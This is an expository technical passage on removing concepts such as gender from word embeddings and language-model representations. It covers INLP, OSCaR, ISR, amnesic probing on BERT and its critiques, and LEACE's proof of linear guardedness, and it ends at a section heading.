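Each round with two classes removes one dimension, so 35 rounds would reduce a 300-dimensional embedding to 265 dimensions. With more classes, the classifier has one weight vector per class, and a round can remove that many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a round reduces the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along $w$. This limit protects the embedding's general structure. For example, two words that are equally female along $w$ stay the same distance apart.

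### Thirty-five rounds on GloVe

For the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in a GloVe embedding and scored them by their component along *he* minus *she*. They labelled the 7,500 words at one end male and the 7,500 at the other end female, and added 7,500 neutral words with a component below 0.03. In each of 35 rounds, they trained a linear support vector machine to distinguish the three classes and removed the directions it used. Since each round can remove up to three dimensions, the procedure may have removed as many as 105 of the embedding's 300 dimensions.

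| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear classifier, male or female | 100% | 49.3% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender | 100% | 0.31% |
| Bias by neighbours for professions, correlation | 0.852 | 0.734 |

The overlap score is 0 when clusters are unrelated to gender. The three association tests with first names were all significant after hard debiasing, but none were after INLP, with p-values of 0.855 for career and family, 0.302 for mathematics and arts, and 0.761 for science and arts.

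However, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this, because INLP only guards against linear classifiers. More surprisingly, an RBF-kernel classifier, the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance. Anyone who had repeated only that test would have concluded that the gender information was gone. Removing information that non-linear classifiers can use is harder, and *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) still calls it an open challenge.

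The clusters disappeared, but the neighbours hardly changed. INLP had removed the directions behind the largest split among the words, so k-means could no longer find it. INLP also stops small groups, such as care jobs and engineering jobs, from lining up on opposite sides of a flat boundary, but it doesn't break them up. A neural network can learn the groups separately, which may be how it reached 85 per cent. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that *chemist* may count as male when judged by its neighbours merely because it lies near other scientific professions that originally leaned male.

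They also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. A linear classifier was 54.4 per cent accurate after ten rounds of INLP, and 80.7 per cent accurate after they instead removed the differences between the ten word pairs from the 2016 paper. They concluded that text encodes gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. But the comparison favours INLP, because INLP trained on the same kind of label that the test used. Ten rounds could also have removed up to 30 dimensions, rather than ten, if the classifiers again had three classes.

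The projected vectors matched human ratings of word similarity better than the originals did. On one standard test, SimLex-999, the correlation rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues found this puzzling, since a projection can only lose information. They suggest that many words have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. The vectors for first names did lose useful information. Before INLP, the nearest neighbours of *Robert* were *Richard*, *William* and *James*, and afterwards the nearest was *Pattinson*. *Sophia* was nearest to *Anna* and *Lydia* before and to *Hagia* afterwards.

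### Labels in place of a direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues had to choose a direction to represent gender, and they judged success by whether words still had a component along it. INLP needs only labelled examples, and it succeeds when no linear classifier can recover the label, a condition called linear guardedness. This test is much stricter, and it works for any property that someone can label, such as tense or part of speech. Researchers soon used INLP for amnesic probing, which removes a property from a language model's representations to test whether the model uses it. Later methods achieve linear guardedness in a single step.

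The labels for the 15,000 words in the GloVe experiment, however, came from the old direction, *he* minus *she*, and not from human judgement. This guaranteed the starting accuracy of 100 per cent, because the two groups were taken from opposite ends of that direction. Later rounds look for other directions that help to predict a word's position along it. INLP learns its directions from data, but in this experiment it still relies on the 2016 definition of gender.

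A word that is gendered in a way *he* minus *she* does not capture may be labeled neutral, so INLP may leave that part of its meaning in place. If sports words lean male, the difference between sport and other topics helps predict the label, so INLP removes some of that difference as if it were gender.

The circularity also limits what the good results show. The classification, clustering and neighbour tests all use the original *he* minus *she* scores, so success means that a linear classifier can no longer recover those scores. That is a fair reply to Gonen and Goldberg, who had measured bias in the same way, but it doesn't show that the vectors contain no gender information. The failures are more informative, because the neural network recovered gender even under this narrow definition. The association tests are a partly independent check, though the training words probably included common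 first names.

Ravfogel and colleagues recognise the problem in *nullspace projection* (2020), the notes published with their code and vectors. They urge users not to treat the vectors as "gender-neutral embeddings", because one simple definition of gender guided the process. The labels have nevertheless become a benchmark. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) test their method on 21,996 GloVe words labelled male, female or neutral by their component along a gender direction.

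### Predicting professions from biographies

A second experiment avoided this circularity by taking gender from pronouns. It used the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (2019). De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues built it by searching a web crawl for lines that begin with a name, "is a" and a job title. They collected 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence.

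De-Arteaga and colleagues measured bias by the gap in true positive rates, the difference between the shares of women and men in an occupation whom the classifier identifies correctly:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{woman}, y) - P(\hat{y} = y \mid \text{man}, y)$$

Here $y$ is the true occupation and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted one. A classifier based only on which words appeared in a biography correctly identified 71 per cent of male surgeons but 54.5 per cent of female surgeons. Women were 14.6 per cent of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6 per cent of those it correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would make the existing imbalance worse.

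Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as *Mrs* narrowed the gaps with little effect on accuracy. Classifiers could still predict gender correctly from the remaining text 65.5 to 68.2 per cent of the time, even when every occupation had equal numbers of men and women. The most useful words included *women*, *husband* and *mother*, but there were too many weaker clues to delete them all.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to the vectors of the 393,423 biographies still available, without changing the text. They trained each gender classifier on a single randomly chosen profession, because gender might otherwise remain detectable among nurses even after it was no longer detectable across the whole dataset. They then retrained the profession classifier on the projected vectors. The table gives the results for word counts, summed fastText word vectors and the language model BERT. The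 gap shown is the root mean square of the gaps for the 28 professions.

| | Word counts | fastText | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of INLP | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Accuracy before | 78.2% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Accuracy after | 80.1% | 73.0% | 75.2% |
| Gap before | 0.203 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| Gap after | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.095 |

INLP roughly halved the gap for fastText and BERT, but accuracy fell by five to six points. That drop is not surprising, since 150 rounds remove half of fastText's 300 dimensions and 300 rounds remove up to 300 of BERT's 768. Word-count vectors have many thousands of dimensions, so losing 100 matters less. The gaps also became less correlated with the share of women in each profession. For fastText, the correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425, whereas De-Arteaga and colleagues had reported 0.71 after deleting names and pronouns.

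Even perfect linear guarding would not necessarily close the gaps. It can give male and female surgeons the same average score for "surgeon", but the classifier chooses the profession with the highest score, and two groups with the same average can differ in how often "surgeon" scores highest. Ravfogel and colleagues say that INLP tends to improve fairness measures like this one but is not designed to guarantee them.

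The learned directions also become harder to interpret in later rounds. In the fastText vectors, the first direction separates *he* and *his* from *she* and *her*, and the second has *midwifery* and *feminist* at its female end. The tenth has the numbers 82 and 92 at one end and *ASP.NET*, a programming framework, at the other. Ravfogel and colleagues could not tell whether such directions reflect subtle differences between men's and women's biographies or accidents of the data. The number of rounds is therefore a poor measure of how many dimensions gender occupies. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that the number of rounds also depends on choices in the analysis.

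In a controlled experiment with tweets, INLP reduced accuracy more when the property being removed was correlated with the label. The task was to predict whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the property to remove was whether it was in African American or Standard American English. When each dialect made up half of the happy tweets, accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80 per cent of the happy tweets were in African American English, INLP reduced the gap in true positive rates between the dialects from 0.45 to 0.15, but accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some of that drop was intended, because the classifier had been using dialect as a shortcut. But 0.67 is well below the 0.76 that the classifier reached when dialect didn't help it predict sentiment, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too.

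### Rotating concepts apart

Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, object that projection also removes gender from words whose meaning includes it. They used a natural language inference model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With ordinary GloVe vectors, the model gave a 97 per cent probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies "A woman sold a watch". After projection, the probability fell to 16 per cent.

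Their alternative, Orthogonal Subspace Correction and Rectification (OSCaR), keeps both gender and occupation but makes their directions perpendicular. It leaves one direction, $v_1$, where it is and rotates the other, $v_2$, within the plane that contains both. All other words turn by a smaller amount that depends on their position in the plane, and their components outside the plane stay the same. If $\theta'$ is the angle between the two directions, a word that lies between them at an angle $\phi$ from $v_1$ turns by

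$$\theta_x = (90^\circ - \theta')\, \frac{\phi}{\theta'}$$

Suppose the directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are 60 degrees apart. A word along $v_2$ turns by 30 degrees and ends up perpendicular to $v_1$. A word halfway between the two turns by 15 degrees, and a word along $v_1$ does not move. Similar formulas cover the rest of the plane, so words that start close together stay close.

In the experiments, $v_2$ was the difference between *he* and *she*, and $v_1$ was the first principal component of a list of occupations. This choice of $v_1$ is questionable because the first principal component is the direction in which the words vary most, which may reflect gender stereotypes or the status of the jobs rather than anything common to occupations. For instance, an example in *VERB* (2021), a tool for visualising debiasing methods, uses a list with *engineer*, *scientist*, *lawyer* and *banker* as well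 as *nurse*, *homemaker*, *maid* and *receptionist*.

Dev and colleagues tested whether the inference model stopped making stereotyped inferences but still made valid ones. In the neutral pairs, an occupation in one sentence should imply nothing about the gender in the other. The valid pairs use words such as *lady* and *woman*, where the model should find an implication, or *lady* and *man*, where it should find a contradiction. The table shows the share of pairs that the model judged correctly with GloVe vectors.

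| Method | Neutral pairs | Valid implications | Valid contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Projection of *he* minus *she* | 39.7% | 86.5% | 71.3% |
| Hard debiasing | 32.7% | 89.1% | 75.2% |
| INLP | 53.9% | 79.3% | 63.4% |
| OSCaR | 41.4% | 91.1% | 75.9% |

INLP reduced stereotyped inferences more than the other methods did, but it also lost more valid ones. OSCaR was slightly better than a single projection on the neutral pairs and kept more of the valid inferences, but the model still got most of the neutral pairs wrong. OSCaR did better when Dev and colleagues applied it to the input embeddings of the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning. RoBERTa then got almost all the valid inferences and 58.8 per cent of the neutral pairs right, compared with 44.0 per cent of the neutral pairs with INLP.

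### Repeating the rotation

Aboagye, Zheng and colleagues found in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vectorized Language Representations with Iterative Orthogonalization* (2023) that OSCaR often fails to make the two concept directions perpendicular. When they estimated the directions again from the rotated words, the dot product between gender and pleasantness had risen from 0.029 to 0.128. OSCaR rotates words around the origin. If all the relevant words lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, they turn by about the same angle, and so do the differences between them, so the angle between the two concepts hardly changes.

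Their method, iterative subspace rectification (ISR), moves the centre of rotation. It defines each concept by two word lists, such as male and female words ($A$ and $B$) or pleasant and unpleasant words ($X$ and $Y$), and repeats these steps:

1. Average the vectors in each list to get $\mu_A$, $\mu_B$, $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$.
2. Subtract the average of these four points from every word vector, so that this point becomes the origin.
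3. Apply OSCaR's graded rotation to the directions $\mu_A - \mu_B$ and $\mu_X - \mu_Y$.
4. Add the average back to every vector.

The dot product fell to 0.007 after one round and to zero, to three decimal places, after three.

ISR also brings WEAT scores close to zero, but mostly because the two calculations are nearly the same. For vectors of length 1, the numerator of the WEAT effect size is exactly

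$$(\mu_X - \mu_Y) \cdot (\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

which is the dot product that ISR sets to zero. A better test fits the method on half of each word list and computes WEAT on the other half, as Aboagye and colleagues also did.

They introduced another measure, Self-WEAT (SWEAT), to check whether the concepts survive. It randomly splits the male words and the female words into two halves each, runs WEAT between the halves, and averages the scores over ten splits. A high score means male words are still closer to other male words than to female ones. The results for gender and pleasantness are as follows.

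| Method | WEAT, same words | WEAT, held-out words | SWEAT for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.334 | 0.331 | 1.767 |
| Projection | 0.082 | 0.033 | 1.269 |
| Hard debiasing | 0.337 | 0.277 | 1.196 |
| INLP | 0.129 | 0.109 | 0.553 |
| OSCaR | 0.218 | 0.103 | 1.587 |
| ISR | 0.009 | 0.087 | 1.768 |

ISR loses most of its advantage in WEAT on held-out words. For gender and careers, its score rises from 0.012 on the words used for fitting to 0.373 on the others, while INLP reaches 0.184. Aboagye and colleagues reply that words are not interchangeable samples, so half a list may define a concept poorly. Their point is reasonable, but anyone who debiases an embedding wants the effect to extend to words not on the list.

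ISR's advantage is much clearer on SWEAT. INLP removes most of the distinction between male and female words, while ISR keeps all of it by this measure. Like any WEAT effect size, though, SWEAT shows only that the two groups are still distinct and doesn't measure how far apart they are.

Aboagye and colleagues also argue that ISR makes an embedding more interpretable. Once gender and pleasantness are perpendicular, one can rotate the whole space so that gender becomes the first coordinate and pleasantness the second, without changing any distance or cosine. A program that ranks résumés could then ignore the gender coordinate, while one that works out whom a pronoun refers to could use it.

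Each coordinate has a clear meaning, since it measures position along the line between two word lists. But ISR makes only the averages of the lists neutral. If *career* leans male and *salary* leans equally far female, the two cancel out in the average. ISR also leaves the dimensions outside the plane of rotation unchanged, so they can still contain the kind of gender information that Gonen and Goldberg recovered. Dropping the gender coordinate would be another projection along a single direction, and it could leave as much gender information behind as dropping GN-GloVe's did.

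The method extends to three concepts, but the results depend on how much the concepts overlap. Aboagye and colleagues separated gender, pleasantness and the difference between common American and Mexican names. After five rounds, the association between the names and pleasantness had fallen from 1.15 to 0.14, and the SWEAT scores had hardly changed. They then replaced the American and Mexican names with typical male and female first names. The direction for these names had a dot product of 0.82 with the direction for gendered words such as *he* and *she*. Ten rounds made the two directions almost perpendicular, but the SWEAT score for gendered words fell from 1.77 to 1.10.

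## Removing a property to test whether a model uses it

INLP gave researchers a way to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the property and checked whether the model's predictions got worse, which would suggest that the model had relied on it. If the removal had little effect, they inferred that the property contributes little to how the model does the task. Both inferences depend on how precise the removal is.

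### Deleting grammar from BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested BERT, which is trained to predict hidden words in text. Its last layer gives each word a vector of 768 numbers, and an output layer turns this vector into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. They ran INLP on the last-layer vectors until a linear classifier was at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then fed the projected vectors to the unchanged output layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

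"Amnesic Probing" removed six properties, one at a time. Two were sets of part-of-speech labels, a coarse one with 12 classes and a fine one with 45. The others were dependency labels (41 grammatical roles, such as subject and object), named-entity labels (such as person and place), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

Any projection loses some information, so one control removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. Removing a property counts as evidence that the model uses it only if this does more damage than removing the random directions. A second control restores the property by attaching a code for its correct label to each projected vector and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

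The main experiment left every word visible, including the one BERT had to predict, so the task was close to copying. BERT got about 94 per cent of words right before any property was removed.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | After returning the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
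| Fine parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
| Phrase starts | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| Phrase ends | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The phrase boundaries are the clearest example of a property that is easy to read from a layer without the output depending on it there. Probes found them 83 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for always guessing the most common label, yet removing them made word prediction very slightly better. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from removal (0.085, $p = 0.87$), though six points are too few to establish much of a correlation.

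Elazar and colleagues also hid the words, so that BERT had to guess them from context. Removing coarse parts of speech cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent and on determiners, such as *the*, from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 per cent. In the sentences they inspected, *and*, *of* and *a* became *rotate*, *say* and *final*. This makes sense, because knowing that the missing word is a determiner leaves few candidates, whereas thousands of words are nouns.

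### When the control collapses too

The result for dependency labels is much harder to interpret because both models being compared had nearly stopped working. Accuracy was 7.1 per cent after removing the labels and 12.3 per cent after removing random directions. With 41 classes, INLP can remove 41 directions per round, which over 18 rounds comes to 738 of the 768 dimensions.

That count exaggerates how much INLP removes. In the experiment with hidden words, Elazar and colleagues report 820 directions for dependency labels, but the space has only 768 dimensions, so some directions must overlap. Independently drawn random directions almost never overlap in this way, and 768 of them span the whole space. The random control can therefore delete more than INLP does with the same nominal number of directions.

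This seems to have happened when Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Their control for dependency labels removed 779 random directions, which should leave nothing, and accuracy fell to 4.7 per cent, presumably the score for always predicting the same word. With INLP, accuracy was 8.7 per cent. They concluded that INLP could not establish a link between dependency labels and BERT's predictions, but no removal could have lowered accuracy more than a control that erases the entire vector.

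More precise methods remove far fewer directions. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also tried LEACE, a later method that prevents linear classifiers from detecting a property while changing the vectors as little as possible. For the random control, they removed one direction per class. The table shows word accuracy when the words are visible.

| Property removed | INLP | Its random control | LEACE | Its random control |
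|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

The original conclusion holds up, but the effects are smaller than first reported. Removing dependency labels with LEACE lowers accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 87 in the 2020 experiment, so most of the original drop came from damage to other information. A simpler method, mean projection, removes only the directions that separate each class's average from the average of the other classes. It lowered accuracy somewhat more than LEACE did, to 79.5 per cent when it removed dependency labels and 65.4 per cent when it removed fine-grained parts of speech.

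Removing random directions is a weak control. Removing 41 of 768 lowers BERT's score by less than half a point, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of the directions the output layer uses. Removing almost any set of directions that a classifier had learned would do more damage. The comparison therefore rules out the mere loss of dimensions as the explanation for a larger drop, but not the loss of other information that happens to lie along the same directions.

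The control that returns the labels is more useful here. Returning dependency labels brought accuracy to 96.6 per cent after LEACE had removed them, compared with 87.1 per cent after INLP. Even this control may overstate how much accuracy the labels restore, since retraining the output layer may also teach it to make better use of the remaining dimensions.

### Properties that disappear together

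*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a classifier trained to detect one property may also rely on another, even when the first is enough for perfect accuracy. Support vector machines, which INLP uses, choose the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and using a second property can widen that gap.

In the following invented example, two numbers represent each text. The first encodes profession, positive for surgeons and negative for nurses. The second encodes gender, positive for men and negative for women. The male nurse and the female surgeon have gender values further from zero, as they might if writers stress gender when it is unexpected.

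| Text about a | Before | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Female surgeon | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

The second number alone predicts gender perfectly, but it leaves the first two texts at a distance of only 1 from the boundary. The sum of the two numbers also predicts gender perfectly, and it puts all four texts at a distance of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The support vector machine therefore returns the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, which gives profession half the weight.

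Projecting out this direction gives the last column. Before the projection, a classifier that used only the first number, ignoring gender, identified the profession correctly in all four texts. Now it has no information about profession for two of them, and under amnesic probing the drop in accuracy would count as evidence that it had used gender. Gender can also still be read from the other two texts. A second round of INLP would remove the remaining direction, and with it all the other information. Across the four texts, profession does not predict gender at all, but the two only have to agree in the texts nearest the boundary for amnesic probing to give this false result.

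To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a given property, so using that property could not help the classifiers. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as *never*. They then used INLP to remove negation, fitting it on data in which negation and contradiction were correlated to varying degrees. Whenever there was any correlation, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. For two similar classifiers of tweets, removing the writer's gender or race reduced accuracy to below 60 per cent on a task with two possible answers.

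Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing would wrongly indicate that these classifiers used the property. The random control would not prevent this mistake, because removing a few random directions does little harm. Returning the labels might prevent it, because if INLP has destroyed the information about a tweet's sentiment, adding its author's race back can restore accuracy only as far as race predicts sentiment.

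Balancing the data helps when researchers know which other property is involved. When negation and contradiction were uncorrelated in the data, the contradiction classifier did not collapse. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) instead trains classifiers for the unwanted concept and the main task together and requires their directions to be perpendicular. In the paper's example, a classifier for grassy backgrounds might otherwise learn to look for a cow's horns. The method needs labels for the main task and works best if the model represents the two concepts in perpendicular directions.

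Balancing the data could not separate part of speech from word identity in BERT. *And* is nearly always a conjunction, so a direction that singles out *and* also helps to predict the label "conjunction". Removing part of speech may therefore also remove the identity of common words. This is another possible explanation for the collapse on conjunctions and determiners, since these classes have few members, which makes each word easy to single out. Elazar and colleagues call the removed information only an approximation of the property and urge caution about causal conclusions.

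### Removing the right answer without effect

Removal can also take out too little. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, looked for this problem in a task where two features determine the answer. "She bought a poodle" implies "She bought a dog", but "She did not buy a poodle" does not imply "She did not buy a dog". Whether the inference holds depends on how the two nouns are related and whether the context reverses its direction. A model that gets such pairs right should need both features, unless it uses a shortcut the researchers overlooked.

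One of their models, a version of RoBERTa trained on related examples, was right 79.8 per cent of the time. Removing either feature with INLP changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, and removing the combination of the two raised it by 0.3 points. They then removed the correct answer, treating it as another property. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points in this model and by 16.5 points in a second. It hardly changed in the other three, although in two of those the answer had barely been readable before the removal.

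By the criterion of amnesic probing, the first model does not use information about the correct answer when it predicts that answer. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this result to redundancy. With only two or three classes, INLP removes few directions, so the same information may remain elsewhere in the large representation.

However, redundancy does not fully explain the numbers. Removing the answer cut a linear probe's accuracy from 78.1 to about 40.6 per cent, while the model still scored 78.2 per cent from the same vectors. Rozanova and colleagues describe the model's last classification layer as linear. If everything after the intervention was linear, the model was itself a linear classifier that could still recover the answer, and the probe had failed to find it. But the usual RoBERTa classifier also has a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation function, which may have recovered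 the answer from a form that no linear probe could detect. In either case the removal had failed, so the unchanged accuracy does not show what the model uses.

Removing a few random directions did not change accuracy either, so the random control was uninformative. Rozanova and colleagues also ran the reverse control, keeping a few random directions and deleting the rest. Three were sometimes enough to match the full model's accuracy, but other draws gave far lower accuracy. A single random draw can therefore mislead, so they recommend comparing against several.

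Their alternative, mnestic probing, keeps only the directions that INLP would have removed. If $P$ is INLP's combined projection, amnesic probing passes $Px$ to the rest of the model and mnestic probing passes

$$(I - P)\,x$$

They added the directions back round by round and measured how fast accuracy recovered. Accuracy rose steeply for the correct answer and the combined features, much faster than with random directions, and nearly as steeply for the relation between the nouns. It rose little faster than chance for the effect of context, so the test did not show that this feature mattered.

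Keeping a subspace tests whether it is enough for the task, and a steep rise in accuracy shows that it is. A drop after removing the subspace is supposed to show that the model needs it. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction between amnesic probing and activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a representation from one input into another and checks whether the output changes to match. Mnestic probing also keeps any correlated features that the probes picked up. Accuracy will eventually approach that of the full model as more directions are restored, so only the speed of the recovery is informative.

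### What later layers rebuild

Only the output layer follows the last layer, but if a property is removed earlier, later layers may restore it. Elazar and colleagues tested this by removing coarse parts of speech from one layer of BERT at a time and training new probes on the layers above. When the words were visible, removal from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal from the upper layers. BERT's layers are nonlinear, so they can turn what INLP leaves behind back into a form that a linear probe can detect.

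Results from earlier layers also change how to interpret the result for phrase boundaries. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about where phrases start did the most harm at layers 5 and 7, although the loss was small. Removing information about where phrases end did the most harm at layer 6. So BERT may use phrase boundaries midway through its computation and no longer need them at the end, which the experiment on the last layer could not have shown.

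Researchers still run into the problem with newer models. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) studies Pythia-70M, a small language model that had memorised some passages. Projecting out the direction a probe used to detect memorised text cut the probe's signal at that layer from 0.643 to 0.161, but the signal had partly recovered two layers later. The model kept reciting the passages, and the probability of each word fragment fell by at most about 11 per cent. The paper presents this as evidence that recognition and recitation use separate directions. That may be right, but removal at a single layer is weak evidence for it because the signal partly came back.

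One remedy is to repeat the projection at every layer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removes a single direction at all 80 layers of a model to see whether its responses still derail. The number of derailed responses fell from 21 out of 50 to 9 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. The direction therefore contributes to derailment, but something else produces the remaining cases.

Another precaution is to check the removal by training a new probe afterwards. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that the variable is often still readable after researchers delete the direction that the first probe found.

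### Erasing a property or changing it

A researcher can also use INLP's classifiers to change a property instead of removing it. The AlterRep method pushes a vector across each classifier's boundary, so that the representation of a singular noun looks plural. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", where BERT must choose between *lock* and *locks*. They trained separate probes to measure how completely each method changed the number of the subject (*boy*) and how well it preserved the number of the other noun (*keys*).

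On a scale from 0 to 1, INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for preserving the other noun. AlterRep, using the same classifiers, scored 1.00 and 0.72. Canby and colleagues suggest that removing a property creates a representation that no real sentence could produce. For example, *boy* has a plural, *boys*, but English has no form of the noun without grammatical number.

This also makes the completeness score hard to interpret. A removal counts as complete only if the separate probe then gives singular and plural equal probabilities. But the probe was trained only on ordinary representations, so there is no reason to expect equal probabilities on a strange one, even if the removal worked. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which may account for part of INLP's low score.

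In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for comparing methods like these against known effects. They set rules for how variables such as gender, education and work experience influence each other, and had GPT-4o write texts with the resulting values. To find the effect of one variable, they changed it, updated the variables that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same template and persona. The difference between a model's predictions for the two texts is the effect that an explanation of the model should report. The benchmark covers CVs, interviews with nurses about violence at work, and forum posts about symptoms.

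They scored explanations of individual predictions on two measures. The first was distance from the known effects, where 0 is perfect. The second was how often the explanations put the effects of two changes in the right order, where guessing would be right about half the time. The best method finds similar texts with a different value of the variable and compares the model's predictions for them. On the symptom data, its distance was 0.36 and it ordered 75 per cent of comparisons correctly. LEACE had a distance of 0.65 and ordered 46 per cent correctly.

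LEACE had the worst overall average of the seven methods, but Toker and colleagues tested it only on the symptom data and on three of their five models. On the same data, asking a language model to rewrite the text did slightly worse than LEACE, with a distance of 0.67 and 36 per cent of comparisons in the right order.

They did not use LEACE on the other datasets because they interpret erasing a concept as making it absent. A patient can have no headache, but changing an applicant's gender replaces one value with another, so they call erasure "ill-defined" for gender. The objection is sound if we want to know what the model would have predicted for the same applicant with a different gender. It is weaker if we want to know whether the model needs to tell men from women at all, since erasure is meant to make them indistinguishable.

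Even for symptoms, erasing information about a property is different from representing the property as absent. LEACE moves the representations of patients with and without a headache until no linear classifier can tell them apart, but it does not turn the first group's representations into the second's. Part of its low score may therefore reflect a mismatch between what it does and what the benchmark measures.

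Changing the text does make it possible to measure the effect of gender. For the CVs, Toker and colleagues added up how much the predicted probabilities of the possible ratings changed when the applicant's gender changed. The total was 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for DeBERTa, a smaller model that they had trained on the dataset, compared with 0.37 under the rules that generated the data. They suspect that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic details. But GPT-4o had not been trained on this dataset, so there was little reason to expect it to match the dataset's rules. Under those rules, gender affects an applicant's rating only through other variables such as education and work experience, so the two versions of a CV can also differ in qualifications. Erasing gender from a model's representation of the original CV would leave those qualifications unchanged.

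## Exact removal of what a linear classifier can read

INLP trains one classifier after another because nobody knows in advance which directions the next classifier will use. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) showed that this search is unnecessary. A linear classifier can read a concept only when the classes have different average vectors, so making those averages equal is enough to remove it. The paper's formula, least-squares concept erasure, does this in one step and changes the vectors as little as possible. For gender, it removes one dimension, whereas INLP removed up to 300 from BERT's vectors.

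### Equal averages are enough

Let $x$ be a vector and $z$ its label, such as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. A linear predictor outputs $b + Wx$, and a loss function $L$ measures how badly the output fits the label. The vectors are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant output. A loss is convex if its value at the average of two outputs is never more than the average of its values at each. Squared error and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

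Belrose and colleagues prove that linear guardedness is equivalent to each of these conditions:

- All classes have the same average vector.
- Every coordinate of $x$ has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear predictor has the same average output for every class.

To see why equal averages are enough, take any linear predictor. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. Replacing every vector with the average of its class therefore cannot raise the predictor's loss:

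$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(b + Wx,\, z)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[x \mid z],\, z)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_z\big[L(b + W\,\mathbb{E}[x],\, z)\big]$$

The equality holds because every class average equals the overall average. The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that outputs $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[x]$ for every input, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than the best constant predictor.

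The converse is easiest to see for logistic regression with two classes. Set the weights to zero and let the constant output match $p$, the share of women. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\operatorname{Cov}(x, z)$$

If the covariance is not zero, a small step from the constant predictor in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss, so the constant is not the best predictor. The covariance equals $p\,(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[x])$, which is zero only if the average of women's vectors equals the average of all vectors.

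The guarantee covers a classifier's loss, not its accuracy. Suppose three women have the values −1, −1 and 2 on some coordinate, and three men have 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so logistic regression outputs a constant. Yet the rule "below zero means a woman" is right for four of the six people. Training a probe in the usual way will not find such a rule, but a search for the most accurate boundary could.

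### Whiten, project, unwhiten

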